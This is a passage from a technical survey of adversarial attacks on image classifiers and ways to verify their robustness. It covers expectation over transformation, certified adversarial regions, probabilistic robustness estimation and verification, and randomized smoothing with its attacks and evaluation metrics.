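| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wider CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the standard CNN-7 has higher standard and certified accuracy than both CC-Dist and AD-CERT, despite being trained without a teacher. The verifiers and time limits weren't all the same, but the result is further evidence that careful tuning can matter as much as a new loss. On TinyImageNet, the network doesn't beat either distillation method on both measures.

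α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 images at 1,000 seconds each, so it spent about 832 hours without determining whether those images were robust. Training avoids this long computation because it doesn't have to determine whether an image is robust. It needs only a loss and its gradient, which a short attack and a fast interval calculation provide. Better training can therefore produce networks faster than verifiers can determine how robust they are.

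Timeouts are most common on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, probably because the best mixing weight there is small, so training tightens the bounds less and leaves more work for the verifier. At 8/255, few images time out, and the certified accuracy of the standard network is within 1.34 points of its true robust accuracy.

Kaulen selected ten images per network for the contest: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer, and three that timed out. Other verifiers could improve on α,β-CROWN by settling the images in the last group.

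Allowing more time per image isn't always worthwhile. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 208 hours instead of 1,311, and the same networks still came out best. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of raising certified accuracy with ever longer time limits.

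## Expectation over transformation and the probability of failure: averages in place of the worst case

The attacks and verifiers discussed so far deal with the worst input in a perturbation set. An average can replace all or part of that worst case in three places, and each replacement changes what an attack looks for and what a verifier has to prove.

| Average over | Quantity | What chooses the change |
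|---|---|---|
| test inputs | share of inputs whose minimum margin is positive | an attacker, separately for each input |
| transformations t of one adversarial example x′ | lowest average of m(t(x′)) over all x′ in the perturbation set | an attacker chooses x′, then chance chooses t |
| perturbations of one input | probability that m(x′) is negative | chance alone |

Averaging over test inputs gives ordinary robust accuracy, which still uses the worst case for each image. Attacks and verifiers handle each image separately, so averaging their results afterwards doesn't affect them, but the other two averages do.

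### One adversarial example under many transformations

An attacker who alters a physical object can't control the angle, distance or lighting at which a camera will later see it. Ordinary adversarial images often stop working after small changes of this kind. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, include the changes in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, takes a distribution T of transformations and a wrong label k, and solves

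maximize over x′: average over t of log P(k | t(x′)),

subject to: average over t of d(t(x′), t(x)) < ε.

Here P(k | t(x′)) is the probability that the network assigns to label k after the transformation t, and d is a distance. The constraint compares the original and altered inputs after both are transformed. For a three-dimensional object, x is its surface texture and t turns the texture into a picture, so the constraint limits the visible difference between pictures of the original and altered textures.

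Athalye and colleagues cannot compute an average over infinitely many transformations, so they estimate its gradient by sampling. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so at each step they draw a few transformations, compute the gradient through each one, and follow the mean. For three-dimensional objects they used 40 views per step, and reused up to 80% of them in the next step because rendering is slow. With the viewpoint and lighting fixed, each pixel of the picture is a linear function of the texture, so the gradient is easy to compute. They also replaced the limit ε with a penalty proportional to the distance. Sampling makes the gradient noisy, but this does not harm the result, because they measure success afterwards on new transformations.

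They tested the method on Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, with wrong labels chosen at random. The table shows how often the network gave each kind of answer.

| Altered object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, simulated transformations | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 textured 3D models, simulated views | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle, chosen label "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
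| 3D-printed baseball, chosen label "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The figures for the two printed objects come from 100 photographs of each. The network classified unaltered prints of both correctly every time, so the altered texture caused the errors. In the image test, however, the transformations alone caused many mistakes. The network correctly labeled only 70% of the images that were transformed but otherwise unaltered, though it gave them the chosen wrong label just 0.01% of the time.

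Athalye and colleagues took the photographs while walking around each object, and they note that they did not draw the viewpoints from a defined distribution. The 82% therefore doesn't estimate the average over T that the attack maximized, but it does show that an attack on simulated views can carry over to real ones.

### What a verifier would have to prove

Expectation over transformation is still a search for a single x′. Dreossi and colleagues fit it into their definition by averaging over transformations t in both the distance constraint and the target behavior, which requires the average log-probability of the chosen label to reach β. To rule out such an attack, a verifier would have to prove that this average log-probability stays below β for every allowed x′.

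The small network, with margin m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), shows how this differs from ordinary robustness. Suppose each transformation adds a random shift between −0.2 and 0.2 to x1, and the attacker wants a negative average margin. At ε = 0.6, the attacker can choose (0.6, 0). The shifted copies then have x1 between 0.4 and 0.8. Their average margin is −0.2, so the attack succeeds even though a quarter of the copies keep the correct label.

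At ε = 0.4, the lowest average margin for any x′ is 0.15, at the corners (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.4), so the network withstands the averaged attack. It still misclassifies some shifted inputs, including a quarter of the copies of (0.4, 0). An ordinary verifier that covered every shifted input would correctly report a violation, because it checks the worst case rather than the average.

Sampling helps the attacker more than the verifier here. The attacker can draw as many transformations as necessary to estimate the average for one x′, but the verifier needs a bound that holds for infinitely many x′, so estimates at individual points aren't enough.

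### Using a verifier to certify an attack

An adversarial example can have a high average success rate across transformations and still never work under some of them. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) rules out such exceptions within a region by proving that every input in it is adversarial. As in ordinary robustness verification, the verifier shows that every input in the region gets the same label, but here that label is wrong.

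On the small network at ε = 0.6, consider the rectangle where x1 runs from 0.51 to 0.6 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5. Both ReLU units are on throughout, so the margin is 1 − 2·x1, which is at most −0.02. Linear bounds prove this in one step for the whole rectangle, which covers 6.25% of the perturbation set, while PGD finds one point in it at a time.

The program of Dimitrov and colleagues, PARADE, finds such regions in larger networks as follows:

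1. Run an ordinary attack many times and fit a box around the adversarial examples it finds. The box usually contains some harmless inputs too.
2. Ask a verifier for a linear lower bound on the lead of the wrong label within the box. If the bound is positive everywhere, the whole box is adversarial and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, cut away the part of the box where the bound is most negative, keeping the remaining box as wide as possible, and return to step 2.

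The program doesn't discard a part just because its bound isn't positive yet. A smaller box gives the verifier a tighter relaxation, so the part may pass in the next round.

For changes in pixel brightness, PARADE found a certified region in 193 of 194 cases on five networks. A simpler method, which shrinks all sides of the box equally, succeeded in 141. On the largest network, with about 62,000 neurons, a typical region contained about 10^573 images and took about two minutes to find. The count is so high largely because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. It corresponds to an average of only about 1.5 options per value.

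Dimitrov and colleagues also compared certified regions with regions that had only passed a sampling test. They extended Athalye and colleagues' method to produce 24 regions of rotations, scalings and shears in which, on average, 95.5% of sampled images fooled a digit classifier. In each region, they examined the corner closest to the unaltered image, a smaller region with sides one-tenth as long. Fewer than half of the images were adversarial in 14 corners, and none were in nine of those.

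With three transformation parameters, such a corner makes up only a thousandth of the region, so it barely affects the average. Dimitrov and colleagues also chose the corner where the attack was most likely to fail. But this corner contains the smallest changes, which matter most to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. PARADE certified 44 regions for the same network and transformations, and these can't contain such gaps. PARADE is limited by its verifier, which doesn't scale to networks for large photographs.

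### The probability that a random perturbation fails

If chance alone picks the perturbation, we can ask how often the network errs instead of whether it ever does. Probabilistic robustness requires that

P(m(x′) < 0) ≤ ρ,

where x′ follows a stated distribution over the perturbation set and ρ is the tolerated share of failures. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use this definition with a uniform distribution, in which every point of the set is equally likely.

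The small network at ε = 0.6 gets a different verdict from each target.

| Target | Value at ε = 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| lowest margin | −0.2 | not robust |
| share of perturbations that fail | 9.0% | robust if ρ is 10%, not robust if ρ is 5% |
| mean margin | 0.6 | positive, so the network passes |

We can compute the 9.0% directly. The square has an area of 1.44. Where both units are on, the network errs if x1 exceeds 0.5, which covers an area of 0.11. Where only one is on, it errs in two small triangles near the right-hand corners, with a combined area of 0.02. The failures therefore cover 0.13/1.44 of the square.

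The mean margin is the least informative of these numbers, because large margins on the left of the square offset errors on the right. Large margins can't offset errors in a failure probability, but that probability depends on the distribution of perturbations. All failures lie where x1 is positive. If perturbations can only raise x1 and are drawn uniformly from the right half of the square, the failure rate doubles to 18%, although the network and its adversarial examples are the same.

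An adversarial example is also weaker evidence against a probabilistic claim than against a worst-case one. A single example can't refute a claim that at most 10% of perturbations fail, because refuting it requires evidence about a whole region.

### Estimating failure rates by sampling

The simplest way to support a probabilistic claim is to draw perturbations at random and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent draws is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. So if 1,000 draws produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. For any number of draws without a failure, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number. It doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of input values, which is a great advantage over ordinary verification.

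The bound gives little information about the worst case. At ε = 0.5001, the small network has adversarial examples along the right-hand edge of the square, but they cover only about 0.01% of it. A test with 1,000 random draws misses them about nine times in ten, whereas PGD reaches them in a few steps from most starting points.

Very low failure rates also need very many draws. Supporting a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion draws without a failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce the cost with multi-level splitting, a technique from the 1950s for estimating the probability of rare events. It breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

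1. Draw 10,000 perturbations and find the margin that the lowest 10% of them fall below. This margin becomes the first level.
2. Discard the rest, and copy the remaining perturbations until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or goes back above the level.
4. Find the next level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero. The product of the shares kept in each round estimates the failure probability.

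With a level at 0.5 on the small network, 37.7% of the square has a margin below 0.5, and 24% of that part has a margin below zero. Multiplying the two again gives a failure probability of 9.0%. Using levels saves draws when failures are rarer, because each further tenfold drop in the failure probability adds one more round, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many draws.

Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had already shown that 172 of the properties had counterexamples and 328 did not. Multi-level splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the others, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes and missed the eight rarest violations. Multi-level splitting also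 worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where an estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

If there are no failures, the levels approach the lowest margin and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero when the estimate falls below a threshold, which in one experiment was e^−250, or about 10^−109. A result of zero does not prove that the failure rate is below the threshold, because the random steps may never reach a small isolated pocket of failures.

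In practice, multi-level splitting works as an attack that also estimates how common adversarial examples are. When the estimate is above zero, the method has found actual adversarial examples, but an estimate of zero does not rule them out. The share of test images with an estimate of zero is therefore an upper bound on the share that is robust, like attacked accuracy.

The estimates can also show changes that a yes-or-no verdict would hide. Webb and colleagues tracked how often a digit classifier failed as it was trained against perturbations of up to 0.1. At a radius of 0.2, failures became rarer as training went on. At 0.3, they began to increase again after about 20 passes through the training data.

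### Branch and bound on probabilities

A verifier can bound the failure probability from both sides with certainty, not just with statistical confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) adapts the search that ordinary verifiers use. Its algorithm splits the input region into boxes and, as usual, counts a box as safe if the lower bound on its margin is positive. It also computes an upper bound on the margin, and if that is negative, every input in the box fails. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of the boxes it has settled and splits the others again, starting with the most probable.

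The table shows one stage of such a search on the small network at ε = 0.6.

| Part of the square | Share | Bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from −0.6 to 0.3, in six boxes | 75% | at least 0.1 | safe |
| x1 from 0.51 to 0.6 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5 | 6.25% | at most −0.02 | fails |
| everything else | 18.75% | could have either sign | split again |

At this stage the failure rate must lie between 6.25% and 25%. The verifier can stop with a proof if ρ is 30% or with a refutation if ρ is 5%, but it has to continue if ρ is 10%. An ordinary verifier would have stopped at the first failing box, but here the box only adds to a total, like the regions that PARADE certifies.

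Boetius and colleagues prove that their method is sound, and that it is complete under mild conditions. One condition is that the true probability doesn't lie exactly on the threshold, because then the two bounds would keep tightening forever without settling the question. They leave rounding errors to future work.

They applied the method to three of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks to bound how often each network violates a safety property when all inputs in a large region are equally likely. The exact rates in the last column come from ProVe_SLR, an earlier tool that ran on faster hardware.

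| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min |

For N4,3, proving bounds on the rate takes much more computation than estimating it by sampling. A million random draws would give an estimate within about 0.02 percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence, and a network with 300 neurons can process a million inputs in seconds. After an hour, the proven range is still 0.63 points wide. Boetius and colleagues argue that guaranteed bounds are worth the extra computation in high-risk applications. Their argument is most convincing when a single wrong approval would have severe consequences,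 because a 95% bound can be wrong one time in twenty.

In a test closer to adversarial robustness, they varied two of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network by up to 5% of their range and bounded the probability of each possible output. The 125 problems took 21 seconds each on average. An older tool, SpaceScanner, reportedly averaged 33 minutes on a similar set with better hardware.

The method slows down as the number of input variables grows, since each one adds another dimension to split. Boetius and colleagues measured this on a fairness property called demographic parity, which compares the probability of a favorable decision for a disadvantaged group with that for an advantaged group and typically requires a ratio of at least 0.8. No single input can violate such a property, so an ordinary attack, which searches for one violating input, can't be used. On networks that predict income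 from census data, the method finished in less than 30 minutes with up to seven input variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

For networks with more inputs, splitting on ReLU units is more promising, as it is in ordinary verification. On the small network, splitting on both units gives an exact answer with four parts, because the margin is linear in each part. Inputs that fail with both units on make up 7.6% of the square, those with only the first on 0.7%, and those with only the second on 0.7%. No inputs fail with both off. But the four parts have slanted sides, unlike boxes, and computing the probability of such parts in thousands of dimensions is much harder than computing that of a box.

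*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) nevertheless takes this route. It replaces the margin and the conditions from earlier splits with linear bounds, so each part becomes a set of linear inequalities in the random input. If the input follows a normal distribution, so does every linear function of it, which makes the probability easier to compute. Wang and Tsiotras prove the method sound and complete for ReLU networks. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on problems with a medium or large number of inputs, including image classifiers and benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025.

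For other distributions, they suggest integrating the probability density or using random sampling. With sampling, the bounds on the network are still proven, but the probabilities are estimates, so the result is again only statistical. Research on more efficient methods continues, for example in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026).

Tolerating some failures doesn't make exact verification easier in theory. A verifier for ordinary robustness must decide whether a counterexample exists, while one for probabilistic robustness must measure how many there are. Boetius and colleagues note that the probabilistic problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting solutions also reveals whether there are any, so counting is at least as hard as deciding existence, and most complexity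 theorists believe it is much harder. Sampling avoids this difficulty, but its answer is approximate and has a small risk of error.

### Training a network to withstand most perturbations

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images. Robey and colleagues therefore train the network to withstand all but a share ρ of perturbations, rather than every perturbation including the worst. The natural loss for this aim is the highest loss left after ignoring the worst share ρ, but it is hard to optimize. They instead minimize the average loss over that worst share, known in finance as conditional value at risk.

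This average is stricter than the original aim. On the small network at ε = 0.6 with ρ = 10%, the lowest margin outside the worst tenth of perturbations is 0.02, so the network already meets the original aim. The average margin within that tenth is −0.09, so training would still adjust the network to raise it. To estimate the average, the algorithm draws random perturbations and adjusts a cutoff until about a fraction ρ of the losses lie above it. It doesn't need PGD, and Robey and colleagues report that it takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

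The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column gives the share of test images that remain correctly classified under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under PGD | At least 99% of perturbations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Against PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

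The new method loses almost no standard accuracy and does best in the last column, but it offers no protection against PGD. For at least 87% of the test images, PGD finds an adversarial example even though fewer than 1% of random perturbations cause an error. Even the network with ordinary training does well on random perturbations, so a good result in the last column is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

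The last column also contains estimates, not proofs. Robey and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per image for a related figure. If they drew as few here, an image with a true failure rate of 2% would have about a 40% chance of passing the 99% test.

Random perturbations have less effect than deliberate ones because an input has many values. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes, and a perturbation can have any direction and a length of up to ε. An attacker moves the input the full distance ε straight toward the boundary. A random perturbation spreads its length over all directions, so with 3,072 values it typically moves the input only about ε/55 toward or away from the boundary. The network therefore withstands 99% of random perturbations if the input is more than about 0.042·ε from the boundary. To withstand the attacker, the input must be ε away, about 24 times as far.

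Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with normally distributed inputs. As the number of input values grows, the accuracy a classifier must give up for probabilistic robustness shrinks toward zero for any fixed ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0. They present this as an advantage because it removes a well-known conflict between accuracy and robustness. But the same geometry also weakens the requirement as the number of input values grows, since a fixed share of random perturbations covers less and less of what an attacker can do.

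### Deliberate attacks and natural variation

An attacker doesn't draw perturbations at random, so a low failure probability gives little protection against attacks. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when the adversary is effective. They also acknowledge that their method can miss counterexamples that are rare enough.

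They reply that many failures don't involve an adversary. A self-driving car encounters glare, rain and dirt on the lens by chance, and no one is likely to build a large network for it that never errs. If a verifier reports only "not robust" for every such network, a manufacturer can't use it to decide which one is safe enough. A failure rate can help with that decision, provided that it is low compared with how often the system runs. At one failure in a million, a system that handles a billion images still makes about a thousand errors.

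This defense works only if the distribution resembles the variation that the system will meet. Robey and colleagues vary each pixel independently within a fixed range, which resembles sensor noise but not a change of angle or lighting. The transformations of Athalye and colleagues are closer to real conditions, and robustness to them is easier to verify because rotation, scale and brightness involve only a few parameters, however many pixels the image has. Splitting the input region is too slow for thousands of independent pixels but practical for three or four such parameters, and Dimitrov and colleagues already rely on it to certify their regions of rotated and scaled images.

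## Randomized smoothing: attacking and certifying a classifier that is an average

A low failure rate under random noise does little to protect a network from an attacker, but it can protect a classifier that runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Randomized smoothing builds such a classifier and uses the network's failure rate under noise to guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the classifier's answer.

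Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a base classifier f, usually a neural network, and define the smoothed classifier g as

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + δ) = c).

Here δ is random noise, drawn independently for each input value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise is part of the definition, so g itself is a fixed function. An attack on g looks for a nearby input where the majority changes, and a verifier has to prove that there is none.

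### The certified radius

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class at every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Distance here means L2 (straight-line) distance. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 90%. The formula still gives a valid radius if we replace pA with a lower bound and pB with an upper bound. With σ = 0.5, pA at least 0.9 and pB at most 0.1, the radius is 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

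With two classes, the argument for this case has four steps:

1. An attacker who shifts the input by a distance r also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The old and new clouds overlap.
2. We know only that f gives class A to at least 90% of the old cloud. The worst base classifier is the one that loses the most of this share when the cloud moves. It has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, with class A behind the boundary and the other class in front, where the cloud is heading.
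3. For 90% of the old cloud to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64.
4. The shift brings the center of the cloud closer to the boundary by r, so the share of class A falls to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). That is 75% at r = 0.3, and it reaches 50% only at r = 0.64.

With more classes, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), by similar reasoning. Class A keeps its lead until the two bounds meet at r = R.

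None of this depends on the network's size or structure. Earlier proofs for the same kind of classifier gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues show that R is the largest radius that can be proved from pA and pB alone, because the classifier in step 2 changes its answer just beyond R. A real network usually has a different boundary, so the nearest adversarial example may be farther away than R.

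The small network from the earlier sections comes close to the worst case. With σ = 0.5, it classifies about 78.8% of the noisy copies of (0, 0) correctly, which gives a certified radius of 0.40. Along the x1 axis, the smoothed classifier first errs at a distance of 0.42.

### Sampling, abstaining and the stated confidence

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their certification procedure first runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most common class as its guess for class A. It then draws 100,000 new copies, counts how many the network assigns to that class, and computes a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. It uses one minus this bound as the upper bound on pB. If the lower bound on pA is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius, and otherwise it abstains.

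*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this treatment of pB can waste information. If pA is 0.45 and pB is 0.2, the procedure abstains, although the full formula gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ.

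Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes fewer copies. The procedure returns the most common class if a statistical test shows that its lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000.

The 99.9% refers to the random draws of the certification procedure. For any given input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not constant, so we should expect at most ten false certificates on a test set of 10,000 images. A correct certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, unlike a guarantee of probabilistic robustness.

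*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without random sampling, says that even this error rate is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it requires many more noisy copies. But when all copies agree, doubling their number is enough to cut the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same certified radius.

The confidence also applies to the ideal classifier g, which would need infinitely many copies, not to the program people run. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) stress this difference in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*. Near a boundary of g, the program's answer can change from one call to the next. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius, where g's answer can't change, may still bring pA so close to one half that the program usually abstains.

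### Attacking the average

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, designed an attack on g called SmoothAdv. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so they replace each vote with the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. With F(x)_y as the probability of the correct class y, the attack solves

maximize over x′ within distance ε of x: −log( average over δ of F(x′ + δ)_y ).

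The attack draws m noise samples and reuses them at every step, which makes the search more stable. At each step, it averages the probabilities over these samples and follows the gradient of the negative logarithm of that average.

The order of the average and the logarithm matters. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that takes the logarithm for each noisy copy and then averages, as expectation over transformation does. Suppose that there are two classes and two candidate inputs:

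| Candidate | Probability of the correct class on noisy copies | Average of −log | −log of the average | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 on 40% of copies, 0.9 on 60% | 2.83 | 0.62 | correct |
| Second | 0.4 on all copies | 0.92 | 0.92 | wrong |

The older attack prefers the first candidate, because a few very confident errors raise its score. SmoothAdv prefers the second, which changes the majority.

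Attacking the base network f with ordinary PGD tests whether f errs on an input without noise. On the small network, the nearest adversarial example for f is (0.5, 0), so an attack on f within a distance of 0.45 finds nothing. But the smoothed classifier g errs at (0.45, 0), where only about 48% of the noisy copies keep the correct label. Smoothing moves the boundary closer here because the region of correct inputs is convex. Maho and colleagues explain that the boundary moves away where it curves the other way. An attack on f can therefore miss adversarial examples for g or find points that g classifies correctly.

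### Training on the attack

Salman and colleagues also used SmoothAdv for training. For each training image, they search for an input that fools the current smoothed classifier, add noise to it, and train the base network on the noisy copies. This training offers no guarantee by itself, but the trained classifier goes through the same certification procedure as before. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified at each L2 radius, using the best model for that radius.

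| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, trained on noise | SmoothAdv training | SmoothAdv with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

Training against attacks on the smoothed classifier raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. Training against attacks on the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. As with MTL-IBP, an attack helps to produce a network that is easier to certify, but here the attack has to target the smoothed classifier, because that is the classifier the certificate covers.

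### How far apart the two bounds are

Salman and colleagues measured attacked and certified accuracy, which are upper and lower bounds on true robust accuracy, for the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues. With one noise sample per step, SmoothAdv was a weaker attack than PGD on the base network. More samples narrowed the gap between attacked and certified accuracy, but using more than 128 brought no noticeable improvement.

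They also found that the certified accuracy of their models was higher than the older models' accuracy under attack. So, unless some certificates are false, no future attack can reduce the new models' accuracy to the level SmoothAdv had already reached on the older ones.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports accuracy under attack up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy for the same smoothed models. It attributes the gap to a cautious estimate from only 200 noisy copies of each input. But the comparison is rough, because accuracy under attack leaves out inputs the model misclassified without an attack, and the two figures use different norms. The attack also used adversarial examples made for another model, and attacking the smoothed model directly might have caused more misclassifications.

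*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the certificate to guide an attack. No adversarial example lies within the certified radius, so the attack jumps past it. On the small network, the first jump could go from (0, 0) to (0.44, 0), where the smoothed classifier gives the wrong label. If a jump lands farther away than necessary, the attack computes a certificate for the wrong label at that point. It can then move back toward the original input by almost the full radius of that new certificate, and the label will stay wrong.

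This attack produced the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable methods and reduced the median perturbation by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues conclude that defenders should keep certificates and class probabilities secret. Doing so makes the search harder, but an attacker who has the network can compute both.

Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers using three black-box methods that use only the final label, with up to 2,000 queries. The distance to the adversarial examples they found was at least 30 times the certified radius. Using fewer noisy copies made the classifier harder to attack, because its unstable outputs near the boundary disrupted the attacks' searches. This helps protect against those methods, but it doesn't move the nearest adversarial example for g farther away. The factor of 30 may therefore be due as much to weak attacks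 as to loose certificates.

### Average certified radius

Many papers summarize a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, the mean of R over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using this metric.

The main argument is that Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 1. With σ = 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius, about as much as raising pA from zero to 0.76 on a hard image. Raising pA from zero to 0.49 on the hard image adds nothing, because the image is still misclassified.

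A classifier that gives every input the same label shows the problem most clearly. Its true radius is unlimited on inputs from that class and it is wrong on all others, so with enough noisy copies its average certified radius can be as large as we like. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that has pA = 0.9 on every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1.

| Noisy copies | Same label for every input | pA = 0.9 on every image |
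|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although both classifiers stay the same. With more than 200 copies, the classifier that is wrong on half the images always scores higher.

Sun and colleagues tested whether concentrating on easy images is enough to raise the score in practice. They trained on noisy images as usual, but discarded images with a low pA after an initial period, showed the network the easiest remaining images more often, and searched for noise of the same length that still caused errors on them. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS is an earlier method that treats easy and hard images differently.

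| Training | Average certified radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The last method has the best average and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. The gains behind the higher averages are at least partly real, because certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii, but they object that a single average doesn't show the accuracy lost on unattacked images, which is 9.4 points in this case.

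Researchers have proposed two alternatives. If the number of copies and the confidence level are fixed, a paper can report the certified accuracy at each radius using the best σ for that radius. If these settings vary, it can report the distribution of pA over the test set, estimated from many copies. One model is then better than another in every setting if, for each threshold between 0.5 and 1, pA is above the threshold for more images with that model than with the other.

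### Recent results and the cost of a certificate

When every input gets the same σ, a low value preserves accuracy but can't certify large radii, while a high value can certify larger radii but reduces accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ depend on the input and proves that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant within the certified region. A smoothed classifier first chooses σ, and a second one classifies the input with that noise. Each has its own certified radius, and the smaller of the two applies to the final answer.

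The table compares the certified accuracy of four methods on ImageNet. Each method cleans every noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before classifying it.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single noise level, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Single noise level, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
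| Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing works reasonably well at every radius but isn't the best method at any. At radius 1.0, the best result in the table is 15 points above the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported. At radius 2.0, none of the four methods reaches the 28% that Salman and colleagues reported in 2019.

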